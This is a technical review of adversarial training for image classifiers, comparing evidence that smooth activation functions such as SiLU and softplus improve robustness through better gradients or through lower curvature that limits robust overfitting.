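# Smooth activation functions in adversarial training

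## Adversarial training and the shape of activation functions

Adversarial training teaches a neural network with inputs that an attack has altered to cause mistakes, so that the network becomes harder to fool. Each unit in the network applies a nonlinear activation function, usually ReLU. In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) reported that replacing ReLU with a smooth function raised an ImageNet network's accuracy under attack by nine points, and they credited better gradients. In *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021) credited low curvature instead, and other researchers credit a learnable shape. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) found that smooth functions beat ReLU under some training settings and lose to it under others.

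### Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

A classifier can label a photograph correctly and then mislabel a copy that looks the same to a person. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines adversarial examples formally. If a classifier correctly assigns image x to class c, an altered image z is an adversarial example when it is a valid image, lies within a distance ε of x, and is assigned to any class other than c.

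Papers in this debate almost always measure distance as the largest change to any single colour value, known as the ℓ∞ norm. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, the usual limit is 4/255, so no colour value may change by more than four steps on the scale from 0 to 255. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, the usual limit is 8/255.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defence as a single optimization problem:

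min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, δ is the perturbation, and L is the loss, which grows as the prediction for the true label y gets worse. E is the average over the data. The maximum inside the brackets is the inner step, which finds the perturbation that raises the loss most while the weights are fixed. The minimum outside is the outer step, which changes the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed image while the perturbation is fixed. Training repeats both steps for each batch.

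Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so training relies on an approximation, usually projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point within ε of the image and repeats the update

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each colour value, the direction in which the loss rises. The sign function keeps only that direction, α sets how far each value moves, and Π clips any value more than ε from the original. PGD-k means k such steps. Each step needs a backward pass through the network, and the weight update needs one more, so PGD-10 training takes many times as much computation as ordinary training.

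PGD-1 takes a single step from a random start. Xie and colleagues used it for their ImageNet result, with both the limit and the step size set to 4/255. The random start matters a good deal. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained CIFAR-10 networks with single steps from the unaltered image, and robust accuracy against a strong PGD attack was 0%. With a random start and a slightly longer step, it was 46% after about 12 minutes of training on one graphics card. Training with PGD-7 under the same speed-ups reached about 51% but took 69 minutes.

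### Measuring robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under a specified attack and perturbation size. Clean accuracy is the share it classifies correctly with no attack. The attack must be specified because robust accuracy varies with it. The best-known CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, and its robust accuracy at 8/255 was 56.1% against a single-step attack, 50.0% against PGD-7 and 45.8% against PGD-20.

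PGD can miss harmful perturbations even when it runs for many steps. Croce and Hein ran 100 steps of PGD against a published CIFAR-10 network whose outputs were so extreme that the gradient of the loss rounded to zero in almost every coordinate. This left the attack with almost no gradient to follow, so the network looked robust. Dividing the outputs by a constant, which leaves every decision of the network unchanged, restored the gradient and lowered the measured robustness. Researchers use the term gradient masking for cases like this, where harmful perturbations exist but the gradients are too small or too misleading for the attack to find them.

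Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings. Two are variants of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls. One of these maximizes the usual cross-entropy loss, and the other maximizes a loss that doesn't change when the classifier's outputs are rescaled. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients; it tries up to 5,000 random changes per image and keeps those that help. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but two cases. For 13 classifiers, the drop exceeded ten percentage points.

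Experiments on activation functions need this kind of check more than most, because a new activation function changes the gradients that a PGD attack follows. A higher score under PGD could therefore come from a more robust network or from a weaker attack. Xie and colleagues evaluated their ImageNet networks with PGD-200 but their CIFAR-10 networks with AutoAttack.

### Overfitting and the training recipe

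Robust overfitting is a rise in robust test error late in adversarial training while robust training error is still falling. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found large increases in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their network's robust test error reached a low of 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training. On ImageNet at 4/255, it rose from 62.7% to 85.5%. Ordinary training rarely behaves this way, so people had usually trained for as long as they could.

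Catastrophic overfitting is a different failure, in which a network in single-step training loses its robustness to multi-step attacks, often within a short stretch of training. Wong and colleagues saw accuracy under PGD fall to 0% on the training images. Such a network has learned to withstand little besides one particular single-step attack. A random start helps, but *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) showed that it fails to prevent the collapse at larger perturbation sizes. The paper explains the benefit by noting that a random start makes the average perturbation smaller, which keeps it in the region where a linear approximation of the loss is reasonably accurate.

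Early stopping keeps the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on held-out images and discards the later ones. It can reduce robust error as much as a new algorithm can. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduced TRADES, a widely used alternative loss. TRADES adds a penalty to the ordinary loss on clean images for any difference between the network's predictions on the clean and perturbed versions of an image. Its published robust error on CIFAR-10 was 43.4%, and that result also depended on an early checkpoint. Rice and colleagues got 43.2% from plain PGD training by stopping early. Anyone comparing two activation functions therefore needs to know whether the scores come from the best checkpoint or the last one.

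Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each update, which amounts to penalizing the squared size of the weights. The setting varies between the papers in this dispute, with Xie and colleagues using 0.0001 for their ImageNet ResNets and Singla and colleagues using 0.0005 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Weight averaging replaces the final weights with an average of the weights from many points in training, which approximates combining several networks but takes less computation.

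### The functions and their curvature

ReLU returns its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. LeakyReLU has a small slope k for negative inputs, which makes the jump smaller but does not remove it. Xie and colleagues and their critics both require a smooth function to have a first derivative that is continuous everywhere, so neither ReLU nor LeakyReLU is smooth.

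The smooth alternatives round off ReLU's corner in different ways. Softplus stays above zero for every input, and a factor a in its parametric form can make the bend arbitrarily tight. SiLU multiplies the input by a sigmoid, the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + exp(−x)), and dips slightly below zero for negative inputs, to a minimum of about −0.28. GELU has a similar dip but replaces the sigmoid with Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. Mish also dips below zero, while ELU levels off at −1 for large negative inputs.

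Singla and colleagues introduced activation curvature to the debate. It is the largest second derivative of the activation function, or the fastest rate at which the function's slope changes.

| Function | Formula | Slope at zero | Activation curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, x) | jumps from 0 to 1 | undefined; slope jump 1 |
| LeakyReLU, k < 1 | x if x ≥ 0, kx if x < 0 | jumps from k to 1 | undefined; slope jump 1 − k |
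| Softplus | ln(1 + exp(x)) | continuous, 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Parametric softplus, factor a | (1/a) · ln(1 + exp(ax)) | continuous, 0.5 | a/4 |
| SiLU | x · sigmoid(x) | continuous, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Parametric SiLU, factor b | x · sigmoid(bx) | continuous, 0.5 | b/2 |
| GELU | x · Φ(x) | continuous, 0.5 | about 0.80 |
| Mish | x · tanh(ln(1 + exp(x))) | continuous, 0.6 | about 0.64 |
| ELU | x if x ≥ 0, exp(x) − 1 if x < 0 | continuous, 1 | 1 |

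ELU is smooth only in the form shown here; multiplying its left-hand branch by any factor other than 1 makes the slope jump at zero. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Su and Zhu, 2026) lists a curvature of 0.362 for Mish, but differentiating the formula twice gives about 0.64. The higher value also fits the ranking by Singla and colleagues, who place Mish between GELU and SiLU.

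Functions with a kink are harder to place on this scale. As the factor a grows, parametric softplus approaches ReLU and its curvature grows without limit, so Yu and colleagues list ReLU's curvature as infinite. Singla and colleagues use the jump in slope in place of curvature, which gives ReLU a value of 1, the same as ELU. Both conventions are defensible, but a jump in slope and a rate of change of slope are different quantities, so the shared value of 0.5 for LeakyReLU with k = 0.5 and SiLU does not mean they are equally curved.

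Singla and colleagues argue for low curvature, but Yu and colleagues, who trained one network per setting, report the best robust accuracy at curvatures between 4 and 10. Every smooth function in the table without an adjustable factor has a curvature of 1 or below. Parametric SiLU needs a factor between 8 and 20 to reach the range that Yu and colleagues favour.

Batch normalization adds a further complication. Most image networks contain this layer, which is named after *Batch Normalization* (2015). In its standard form, it shifts and rescales each unit's input to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the current batch, then multiplies the result by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. The activation function usually comes next. Parametric SiLU with factor b is ordinary SiLU with its input multiplied by b and its output divided by b. A network that doubles its learned scale therefore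 gets the bend of a parametric SiLU with factor 2, apart from a constant that the next layer can absorb. The same holds for softplus. The table therefore gives the curvature of each function as defined, but the network can tighten or loosen the bend during training. It can't do this with ReLU, because stretching ReLU's input only stretches its output. How far the scale drifts may depend on weight decay, which some recipes apply to the learned scale and others do not. Wong and colleagues exempted batch normalization from weight decay on ImageNet.

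### Why the slope counts twice

Ordinary training computes a gradient only to update the weights. Adversarial training also needs the gradient with respect to the image, because the inner step uses it to perturb the image. Both gradients depend on the slope of the activation function.

A single hidden unit is enough to see this. Let the unit receive z = w·x + b, apply the activation function σ, and pass v·σ(z) to the output. The chain rule gives

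gradient for the input: v · σ′(z) · w

gradient for the weights: v · σ′(z) · x

The factor σ′(z) appears in both lines. If it is zero, the unit does not affect where the attack moves the image, and the unit's incoming weights get no update from that image.

For two units with inputs of +0.05 and −0.05, ReLU has slopes of 1 and 0. The first unit passes the gradient in full and the second blocks it, although a shift of just over 0.05 would switch the second unit on. Parametric softplus with factor 10, the version that Xie and colleagues used, has the slope 1/(1 + exp(−10x)), or about 0.62 and 0.38 at these inputs, so both units pass some of the gradient. The difference of 0.24 is close to the curvature at zero (2.5) multiplied by the distance between the inputs (0.1).

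The functions differ more away from zero. At inputs of +0.5 and −0.5, this softplus has slopes of about 0.99 and 0.01, nearly the same as ReLU's, while SiLU has slopes of about 0.74 and 0.26. Swapping ReLU for SiLU therefore changes the gradient of many units, so a gain from the swap does not by itself show that the kink was the problem.

PGD and the weight update also use their gradients differently. PGD keeps only the sign of the input gradient, so a change in slope affects an attack step only if it flips the sign of the sum over all units for some colour value. The weight update in these experiments uses the size of the weight gradient too, so every change in slope affects it.

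Smoothness also plays a role in the theory. The outer step computes the weight gradient at the perturbed image, treating the perturbation as fixed while the weights change. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimization, justifies this when the loss is continuously differentiable and the inner step has found a true maximum. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that neither condition holds for their networks, because ReLU and max-pooling (a layer that passes on only the largest of several values) break the first and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Their training loss still fell steadily. A smooth activation function would help with the first condition but not the second.

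*Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) accounts for the ReLU kink in its bounds on how much the weight gradient can change. For a smooth network, it assumes that a small change in the weights or the image changes the gradient by at most a proportional amount. For a ReLU network, it adds a constant to each bound to cover the jump at the kink, and that constant stays the same however small the change is. The resulting bounds allow for a rougher loss surface in adversarial training, but they are upper limits, and a trained ReLU network may be well below them.

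## The case that smooth activations give better gradients

Xie and colleagues set out to challenge the common beliefs that a network must give up clean accuracy to become robust and that its architecture matters little for robustness unless the network gets larger. They argued that ReLU weakens adversarial training because its slope jumps at zero. Replacing it with a smooth function should help the inner step find more harmful perturbations and the outer step make better weight updates.

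The argument about the inner step is most plausible for PGD-1, the attack they trained with, because the whole perturbation then depends on one gradient. Qin, Martens and colleagues (*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, 2019) pointed out that a single step would find the worst perturbation if the loss were exactly linear around the image. But on CIFAR-10, they found that training with one or two steps of PGD produced a highly nonlinear loss surface and 0% robust accuracy under their strongest attack, compared with 45.9% when training with four steps. If a smooth activation function made the loss easier to follow, an attack with few steps could come closer to matching one with many.

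### Changing only the backward pass

In the main experiment, Xie and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, on ImageNet with PGD-1 for 100 epochs (passes through the data) and a weight decay of 0.0001. They tested it with PGD-200 at 4/255. The ReLU network had a clean accuracy of 68.8% and a robust accuracy of 33.0%.

Replacing ReLU outright would change both what the network computes and which gradients it trains on. To separate these effects, Xie and colleagues kept ReLU in the forward pass, where the network turns an image into a prediction. In the backward pass, which computes the gradients, they replaced ReLU's slope, which jumps from 0 to 1, with the slope of parametric softplus with factor 10, which rises gradually. They made this substitution in the inner step alone, in the outer step alone and in both.

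| Softplus slope used in | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Change in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither step | 68.8% | 33.0% | |
| inner step only | 68.3% | 34.5% | +1.5 |
| outer step only | 69.4% | 35.8% | +2.8 |
| both steps | 68.9% | 36.9% | +3.9 |

The inner-step change raised robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by half a point, as one would expect if the network had trained on more harmful perturbations, though the accuracy figures don't measure attack strength directly. The outer-step change improved both accuracies and lowered the training loss, so the network fitted its perturbed training images better. Together, the two changes raised robust accuracy by 3.9 points and left clean accuracy almost unchanged.

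The outer step contributed more. It added 2.8 points on its own and 2.4 on top of the inner-step change, compared with 1.5 points for the inner step on its own and 1.1 on top of the outer-step change. Later summaries can omit this. For example, Yu and colleagues, who prefer an explanation based on peak curvature, describe the 2020 account as one about better gradients while generating adversarial examples, which covers only the inner step.

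This is the best evidence for the gradient explanation, because once training ends, all four networks are ReLU networks with the same layers and the same number of weights. Every network that the softplus slope produced was therefore also available to ordinary ReLU training, so the extra 3.9 points must come from how training chose the weights.

### Why an inexact gradient could help

Training a ReLU network with the softplus slope made it more robust than training it with ReLU's own slope, even though the softplus slope gives a slightly wrong gradient and ReLU's slope gives the exact one everywhere except at the kink. "Better gradients" therefore can't mean more exact ones here.

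One possible reason is that a gradient describes an infinitely small change, whereas an attack step moves every colour value by a finite amount. Suppose an attack raises a unit's input from −0.05 to 0.15. With ReLU, the unit's output rises from 0 to 0.15, but the slope at the starting point is 0, so the gradient predicts no change. The softplus slope there is about 0.38, which predicts a rise of about 0.08. That is still too low, but it is closer, and it reflects the fact that the attack can switch this unit on.

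The softplus slope at any input exactly equals the average of ReLU's slope after random noise is added to that input. The noise follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped, and has a standard deviation of about 0.18 for factor 10. The softplus slope therefore reflects how ReLU behaves near an input instead of at a single point.

A smooth slope helps only when a step carries units across zero. If a unit starts at +0.05 and rises by 0.2, ReLU's slope predicts the change exactly, while the softplus slope predicts a rise of only 0.12. The results of Xie and colleagues would make sense if enough units cross zero for the gain on those units to outweigh the loss on the others, but their accuracy figures don't show how many cross.

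Another possibility is that the softplus slope helps by passing some gradient to units that ReLU has switched off. *The Resurrection of the ReLU* (2025) tested the same kind of substitution in training without attacks, keeping ReLU in the forward pass and using the slopes of other functions in the backward pass. The most successful was B-SiLU, a variant of SiLU introduced in the paper. On CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, a ResNet-18 reached a test accuracy of 76.8% with B-SiLU in both passes and 86.4% with ReLU in the forward pass and B-SiLU's slope in the backward pass. The paper attributes the improvement to revived units. In a VGG-16 network trained with plain ReLU, many units in two late layers were inactive for every image, and the substitution brought such units back into use.

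Those results show that a substitute slope can help when there is no attack to improve. But they don't transfer directly to the ImageNet experiment, because B-SiLU keeps a substantial slope at much more negative inputs than softplus does. At an input of −1, B-SiLU's slope is about 0.40, while the slope of softplus with factor 10 is below 0.0001. The softplus slope therefore passes almost no gradient to a unit whose input is always far below zero. The gains in *The Resurrection of the ReLU* also nearly vanished or became losses on newer architectures. On CIFAR-100, Conv2NeXt scored 83.9% with plain ReLU and between 83.8% and 84.0% with the various substitute slopes. A Swin Transformer trained on a reduced version of ImageNet lost about four points with B-SiLU's slope.

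### More attack steps and longer training

If ReLU's gradients are poor, more computation might make up for them. Xie and colleagues tested this separately for the two steps of adversarial training, generating the adversarial examples and updating the network's weights, while keeping ReLU in both the forward and backward passes.

Training with PGD-2 instead of PGD-1 had much the same effect as using the softplus slope in the inner step, raising robust accuracy and lowering clean accuracy. A ReLU network can apparently recover this part of the gain, but PGD-2 training needs three backward passes per batch, while PGD-1 needs two.

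For the outer step, doubling training to 200 epochs lowered the training loss, as the softplus slope had, but unlike the softplus slope, it did not raise robust accuracy. Longer training therefore did not replace the smoother gradient, probably because of robust overfitting.

This control is a good answer to the objection that the softplus slope merely sped up training and that ReLU would catch up with enough epochs. It doesn't rule out that other changes to the training recipe, such as a different weight decay, would bring a ReLU network to the same robust accuracy.

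### Replacing ReLU in both passes

Xie and colleagues then replaced ReLU with a smooth activation in both the forward and backward passes. Robust accuracy was 38.7% with parametric softplus and 42.3% with SiLU. The SiLU result is the nine-point gain over ReLU that the paper is known for, and clean accuracy also rose to 69.7%.

Following the results from plain ReLU to SiLU divides the 9.3-point gain into three parts:

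- 3.9 points from using the softplus slope in both backward passes (33.0% to 36.9%)
- 1.8 points from using softplus in the forward pass too (36.9% to 38.7%)
- 3.6 points from exchanging softplus for SiLU (38.7% to 42.3%)

The backward-pass experiment ties the first part, about 42% of the total, to gradients. The second part is harder to interpret. Softplus with factor 10 differs from ReLU by at most about 0.07, at zero, so the forward pass changes very little. However, the gradients now match the network exactly, whereas before they came from a different function than the predictions did. Removing that mismatch could improve training, which would fit the gradient explanation. But the finished network is also different, and the attack at test time follows different gradients through it, so the comparison is less clean than the one between four ReLU networks.

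Smoothness alone cannot explain the last 3.6 points, because softplus and SiLU are equally smooth in the sense used in this debate. SiLU bends much more gently, with an activation curvature of 0.5 against 2.5 for this softplus. It also dips below zero for negative inputs and departs from ReLU by up to 0.28 on both sides of zero. Any of these differences could matter. Xie and colleagues tested whether how the function treats negative inputs was responsible, using their own SmoothReLU, which is smooth but returns exactly zero for those inputs.

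SiLU could still improve the gradients because its slope changes less than softplus's when an attack shifts a unit's input. That explanation would depend on how fast the slope changes rather than whether it jumps. Removing the kink could explain up to 5.7 of the 9.3 points, but a defender of the 2020 account needs another property to explain the rest.

The division also depends on the order of the changes. If Xie and colleagues had put SiLU's slope into the backward pass of a ReLU network, the gain from the backward passes might have been larger or smaller than 3.9 points. The figures apply to one order of changes and would not necessarily carry over to other networks.

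### Earlier arguments for a smooth loss

The idea that adversarial training should use smooth activation functions is older than the ImageNet result. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, needed them to prove a guarantee. Standard adversarial training sets a hard limit on the perturbation. They used a penalty instead, so that the inner step looks for the altered input x that maximizes

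L(θ, x, y) − γ · c(x, x₀)

where x₀ is the original input, c is a cost that grows with the squared distance between the two, and γ sets the price of moving away. A high price means small perturbations.

The proof compares the curvature of the loss with that of the penalty. Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the input never changes faster than some rate K. The loss can then curve upwards at a rate of at most K, while the penalty curves downwards at a rate of at least γ. If γ is greater than K, their sum curves downwards everywhere and has a single peak, so simple gradient ascent converges quickly to the worst perturbation. The penalized problem then also meets both conditions of Danskin's theorem, which standard adversarial training fails to meet.

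The argument fails at its first step for ReLU, because the jump in slope means that no finite K exists. Sinha and colleagues also proved that finding the worst perturbation of a ReLU network is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. They recommended ELU or sigmoid functions.

They illustrated the difference on points in a plane, labelled by distance from the centre, so the ideal boundary between the classes is a circle. They trained a tiny network on these points, once with ReLU and once with ELU. The ELU network learned a boundary that was symmetric around the centre, while the ReLU network learned an uneven one that left the network more sensitive in some directions than others.

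This theory gives only limited support to the ImageNet result. It covers only small perturbations, for which γ exceeds K, and Sinha and colleagues found that their method did worse against large perturbations than other forms of adversarial training. A continuous slope is also not enough, because the guarantee depends on the size of K, which grows when the activation function bends more sharply. Softplus with factor 10 bends ten times as sharply as plain softplus, so a network with the same weights would generally have a higher K and a guarantee that covers only smaller perturbations.

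ELU did not keep its advantage in all later work of this kind. *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) compared ELU with ReLU in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, measuring perturbations by their Euclidean length. Without an attack, ELU was slightly more accurate, at 86.0% against 85.2%. At a perturbation length of 1.0, ReLU led by 64.7% to 54.7%, and its training loss had been lower throughout. The method added random noise to the input, and averaging over noise smooths the loss whatever the activation function is, so ELU's own smoothness may have added little.

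Qin and colleagues wanted a smooth loss for a more practical reason. They proposed a training penalty on the gap between the true loss near an image and a linear prediction of it:

| L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ · ∇L(x) |

The inner step searches for the perturbation δ that maximizes this gap, and the outer step then reduces the gap. The method assumes a smooth loss, so the networks used plain softplus. On ImageNet at 4/255, a ResNet-152 trained this way with two attack steps reached 47.0% robust accuracy on the first 1,000 test images. Ordinary adversarial training with 30 steps reached 39.7% and took about five times as long. The gain came from the penalty, and it doesn't show what softplus contributed.

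Their CIFAR-10 results directly compare softplus and ReLU for two training methods. The network was a Wide-ResNet-40-8, a ResNet with wider layers, and the robust accuracies come from their strongest attack at 8/255.

| Training method | Activation function | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | ReLU | 85.6% | 46.9% |
| Adversarial training | Softplus | 85.3% | 49.8% |
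| TRADES | ReLU | 86.3% | 50.8% |
| TRADES | Softplus | 88.1% | 50.5% |

With ordinary adversarial training, softplus raised robust accuracy by 2.9 points. With TRADES, it lowered robust accuracy by 0.3 points but raised clean accuracy by 1.9 points. This was a sign, a year before the ImageNet result, that the benefit of a smooth function depends on the loss used with it. Qin and colleagues gave this little attention because they were interested in the penalty.

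### The exception on CIFAR-10

Xie and colleagues found that the choice of smooth function matters even more on CIFAR-10. They trained a ResNet-18 and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack. Softplus beat ReLU by 2.3 points, and GELU beat it by 0.7. SiLU, the best function on ImageNet, did worse than ReLU, and so did ELU.

The networks with SiLU and ELU also had higher training error than the ReLU network. This is hard to reconcile with the gradient explanation, because better gradients should most directly help a network fit its training images. If only their test error had been higher, overfitting could have been the cause, and smooth functions might still have made training easier. On ImageNet, by contrast, using the softplus slope in the outer step had lowered the training loss.

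Smoothness therefore does not guarantee better training, even in the experiments of Xie and colleagues, who argued for it. They noted that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 is highly sensitive to its settings, and they left the search for settings that suit SiLU and ELU to later work. If such settings exist, the exception would reflect the training recipe more than the functions. A different recipe might likewise have narrowed the nine-point gap for ReLU on ImageNet.

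## The case that low curvature limits overfitting

The gradient explanation does not explain two results. On ImageNet, SiLU beat softplus by 3.6 points although both functions are smooth, and on CIFAR-10, SiLU fitted the training images less well than ReLU. Singla and colleagues would expect the second result because they argue that low activation curvature is what matters, whether or not the function is smooth. In their view, a function that bends gently acts as a regularizer, which keeps the network from fitting its training images too closely. Training accuracy should therefore fall, and the benefit should come from less overfitting.

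### From the activation function to the input Hessian

The theoretical part of the argument starts with a network that has one hidden layer and a single output, whose sign decides between two classes:

f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ · σ(zⱼ), with zⱼ = wⱼ · x

As in the single-unit example, unit j contributes vⱼ · σ′(zⱼ) · wⱼ to the input gradient. Differentiating again replaces the slope with the second derivative and brings out another factor of wⱼ:

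H = Σⱼ vⱼ · σ″(zⱼ) · wⱼwⱼᵀ

The input Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the image changes. Its largest eigenvalue, ν, is the output's greatest upward curvature in any direction.

If the activation function has curvature κ, ν is at most κ · Σⱼ |vⱼ| · ‖wⱼ‖². Halving κ halves this limit if the weights stay the same. But the norms of the incoming weights are squared, so a network could cancel the reduction by making those weights about 41% larger. Singla and colleagues therefore measured ν in adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks and found that it was larger for activation functions with higher curvature, so training had not cancelled the difference.

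### A bound on the smallest fooling perturbation

The link from ν to robustness comes from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*. Their lemma assumes that a quadratic function describes the output well near the image. Let g be the input gradient, c the margin (how far the output must rise before the class changes), and u the direction in which the output curves upwards fastest. If ν is positive, the shortest perturbation δ* that fools the network satisfies

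(‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1) ≤ ‖δ*‖ ≤ (|g·u|/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/(g·u)²) − 1)

where ‖·‖ is Euclidean length.

The lower bound holds because a perturbation of length r can raise the output by at most ‖g‖r + ½νr². No attack can succeed until this reaches c, and solving for r gives the left-hand side. The upper bound comes from an attack that moves the image straight along u. The shortest successful perturbation can't be longer than the one this attack needs.

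If the gradient norm and the margin are both 1, the lower bound is 2 · (√2 − 1), or about 0.83, when ν is 0.5. When ν is 2, it is 0.5 · (√5 − 1), or about 0.62. Quadrupling the curvature thus shortens the guaranteed safe distance by about a quarter. The upper bound is close to the lower one if the gradient points nearly along u. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found this alignment in a CIFAR-10 network fine-tuned on adversarial examples, where it averaged 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1. At that alignment, the shortest perturbation is between 0.83 and 0.89 when ν is 0.5 and between 0.62 and 0.65 when ν is 2.

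The comparison holds the gradient norm and the margin fixed, but a new activation function can change both during training. If ν stays at 2 and the gradient norm falls to 0.5, the lower bound rises from 0.62 to 0.78, which is most of the gain from cutting ν to 0.5 with the gradient norm unchanged. Singla and colleagues offer the argument as intuition and say they do not prove that robustness always falls as activation curvature rises.

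The argument is hard to apply to ReLU. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its input Hessian is zero wherever it exists, and judged by the Hessian alone, ReLU would be the ideal low-curvature function. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring how much the gradient changes over a finite distance, which includes changes at any kinks along the way. Singla and colleagues simply expect similar results for functions with a kink.

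There is good evidence that low curvature of the loss improves robustness. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues penalized curvature directly in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, without adversarial training. Robust accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255 rose from 0.0% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. Changing the activation function affects the loss far less directly than this penalty does. The lemma applies to both training and test images, so it doesn't imply that the difference in performance between them will shrink.

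### The gap between training and test accuracy

The case that low curvature limits overfitting therefore rests on experiments. Singla and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with PGD-10 at 8/255 for 200 epochs and tested them using PGD-20 with five restarts. They held out a tenth of the training images to choose the early-stopping checkpoint. The table reports robust accuracies, and the gap is the difference between training and test accuracy at the end of training.

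| Dataset | Function | Final training | Final test | Gap | Test with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SiLU | 56.15% | 48.91% | 7.2 | 49.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mish | 57.00% | 49.18% | 7.8 | 49.62% |
| CIFAR-10 | GELU | 65.45% | 49.31% | 16.1 | 50.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | ReLU | 82.46% | 49.25% | 33.2 | 51.06% |
| CIFAR-100 | SiLU | 37.81% | 24.29% | 13.5 | 25.82% |
| CIFAR-100 | Mish | 39.65% | 24.27% | 15.4 | 25.88% |
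| CIFAR-100 | GELU | 57.96% | 21.56% | 36.4 | 26.33% |
| CIFAR-100 | ReLU | 79.87% | 18.81% | 61.1 | 25.91% |

The gap grows with curvature on both datasets, from SiLU at 0.5 through Mish and GELU to ReLU, whose jump in slope counts as a curvature of 1. LiSHT, which has the highest curvature of the smooth functions tested, has a larger gap than ReLU.

However, a network can have a small gap without being more robust. On CIFAR-10, SiLU narrowed the gap only by lowering robust accuracy on the training images by 26 points, and its test accuracy was slightly below ReLU's. On CIFAR-100, SiLU lowered training accuracy by 42 points but raised test accuracy by 5.5 points at the end of training.

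Robust overfitting was more severe on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. Between the early-stopping checkpoint and the end of training, the ReLU network lost 1.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.1 on CIFAR-100, while the SiLU network lost 0.5 and 1.5. Early stopping avoids this loss without changing the activation function. With early stopping, ReLU is 1.65 points ahead of SiLU on CIFAR-10 and level with it on CIFAR-100.

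Other regularizers have also done worse than early stopping. Rice and colleagues tried weight decay, cutout (which masks a patch of each image) and mixup (which blends pairs of images) on CIFAR-10. Even with the best setting for each, robust test error at the end of training was between 48.8% and 55.2%, compared with 46.9% for early stopping alone.

SiLU does have a practical advantage on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy often keeps rising after robust accuracy peaks, so early stopping can leave clean accuracy lower than further training would. At the early-stopping checkpoints, SiLU had 52.2% clean accuracy and ReLU had 51.1%, with almost equal robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, early-stopped ReLU was ahead on clean accuracy too, with 81.6% to SiLU's 80.6%.

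The smaller gap also did not appear in an independent experiment. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with PGD-7 for 150 epochs and tested them with AutoAttack. At the end of training, the gap was 54.4 points for SiLU, 57.9 for GELU and 52.1 for ReLU. The SiLU network reached 94.4% robust accuracy on the training images, compared with 89.3% for the ReLU network, which is the opposite of a regularizing effect.

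SiLU also had higher test accuracy in that experiment, at 40.0% against 37.2%. But Stutz and colleagues used only 1,000 test images, so each figure is uncertain by about three points. They saw no clear robustness advantage for the smooth functions. Their experiment differed from that of Singla and colleagues in attack steps, training length and learning-rate schedule. Neither paper establishes which of these differences reversed the effect, but low activation curvature evidently does not guarantee a smaller gap.

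### Varying the curvature of SiLU

Because SiLU, Mish, GELU and ReLU differ in more than curvature, Singla and colleagues also varied the factor b in parametric SiLU. As b increases, the function changes from nearly a straight line to nearly ReLU. They used the same training settings on CIFAR-10 and reported accuracy at the end of training.

| Factor b | Activation curvature | Robust training accuracy | Robust test accuracy | Gap | Clean test accuracy |
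|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 47.00% | 45.24% | 1.8 | 73.57% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 56.15% | 48.91% | 7.2 | 80.55% |
| 2 | 1 | 69.65% | 49.60% | 20.1 | 83.39% |
| 4 | 2 | 83.00% | 49.92% | 33.1 | 84.48% |
| 10 | 5 | 89.20% | 50.63% | 38.6 | 83.57% |

Robust training accuracy nearly doubles as the factor grows from 0.5 to 10, which is the clearest evidence that curvature controls how closely a network fits its training images. The ordinary SiLU network could have achieved the same effect as a factor of 10 by learning larger batch normalization scales, but its much lower training accuracy suggests that it did not.

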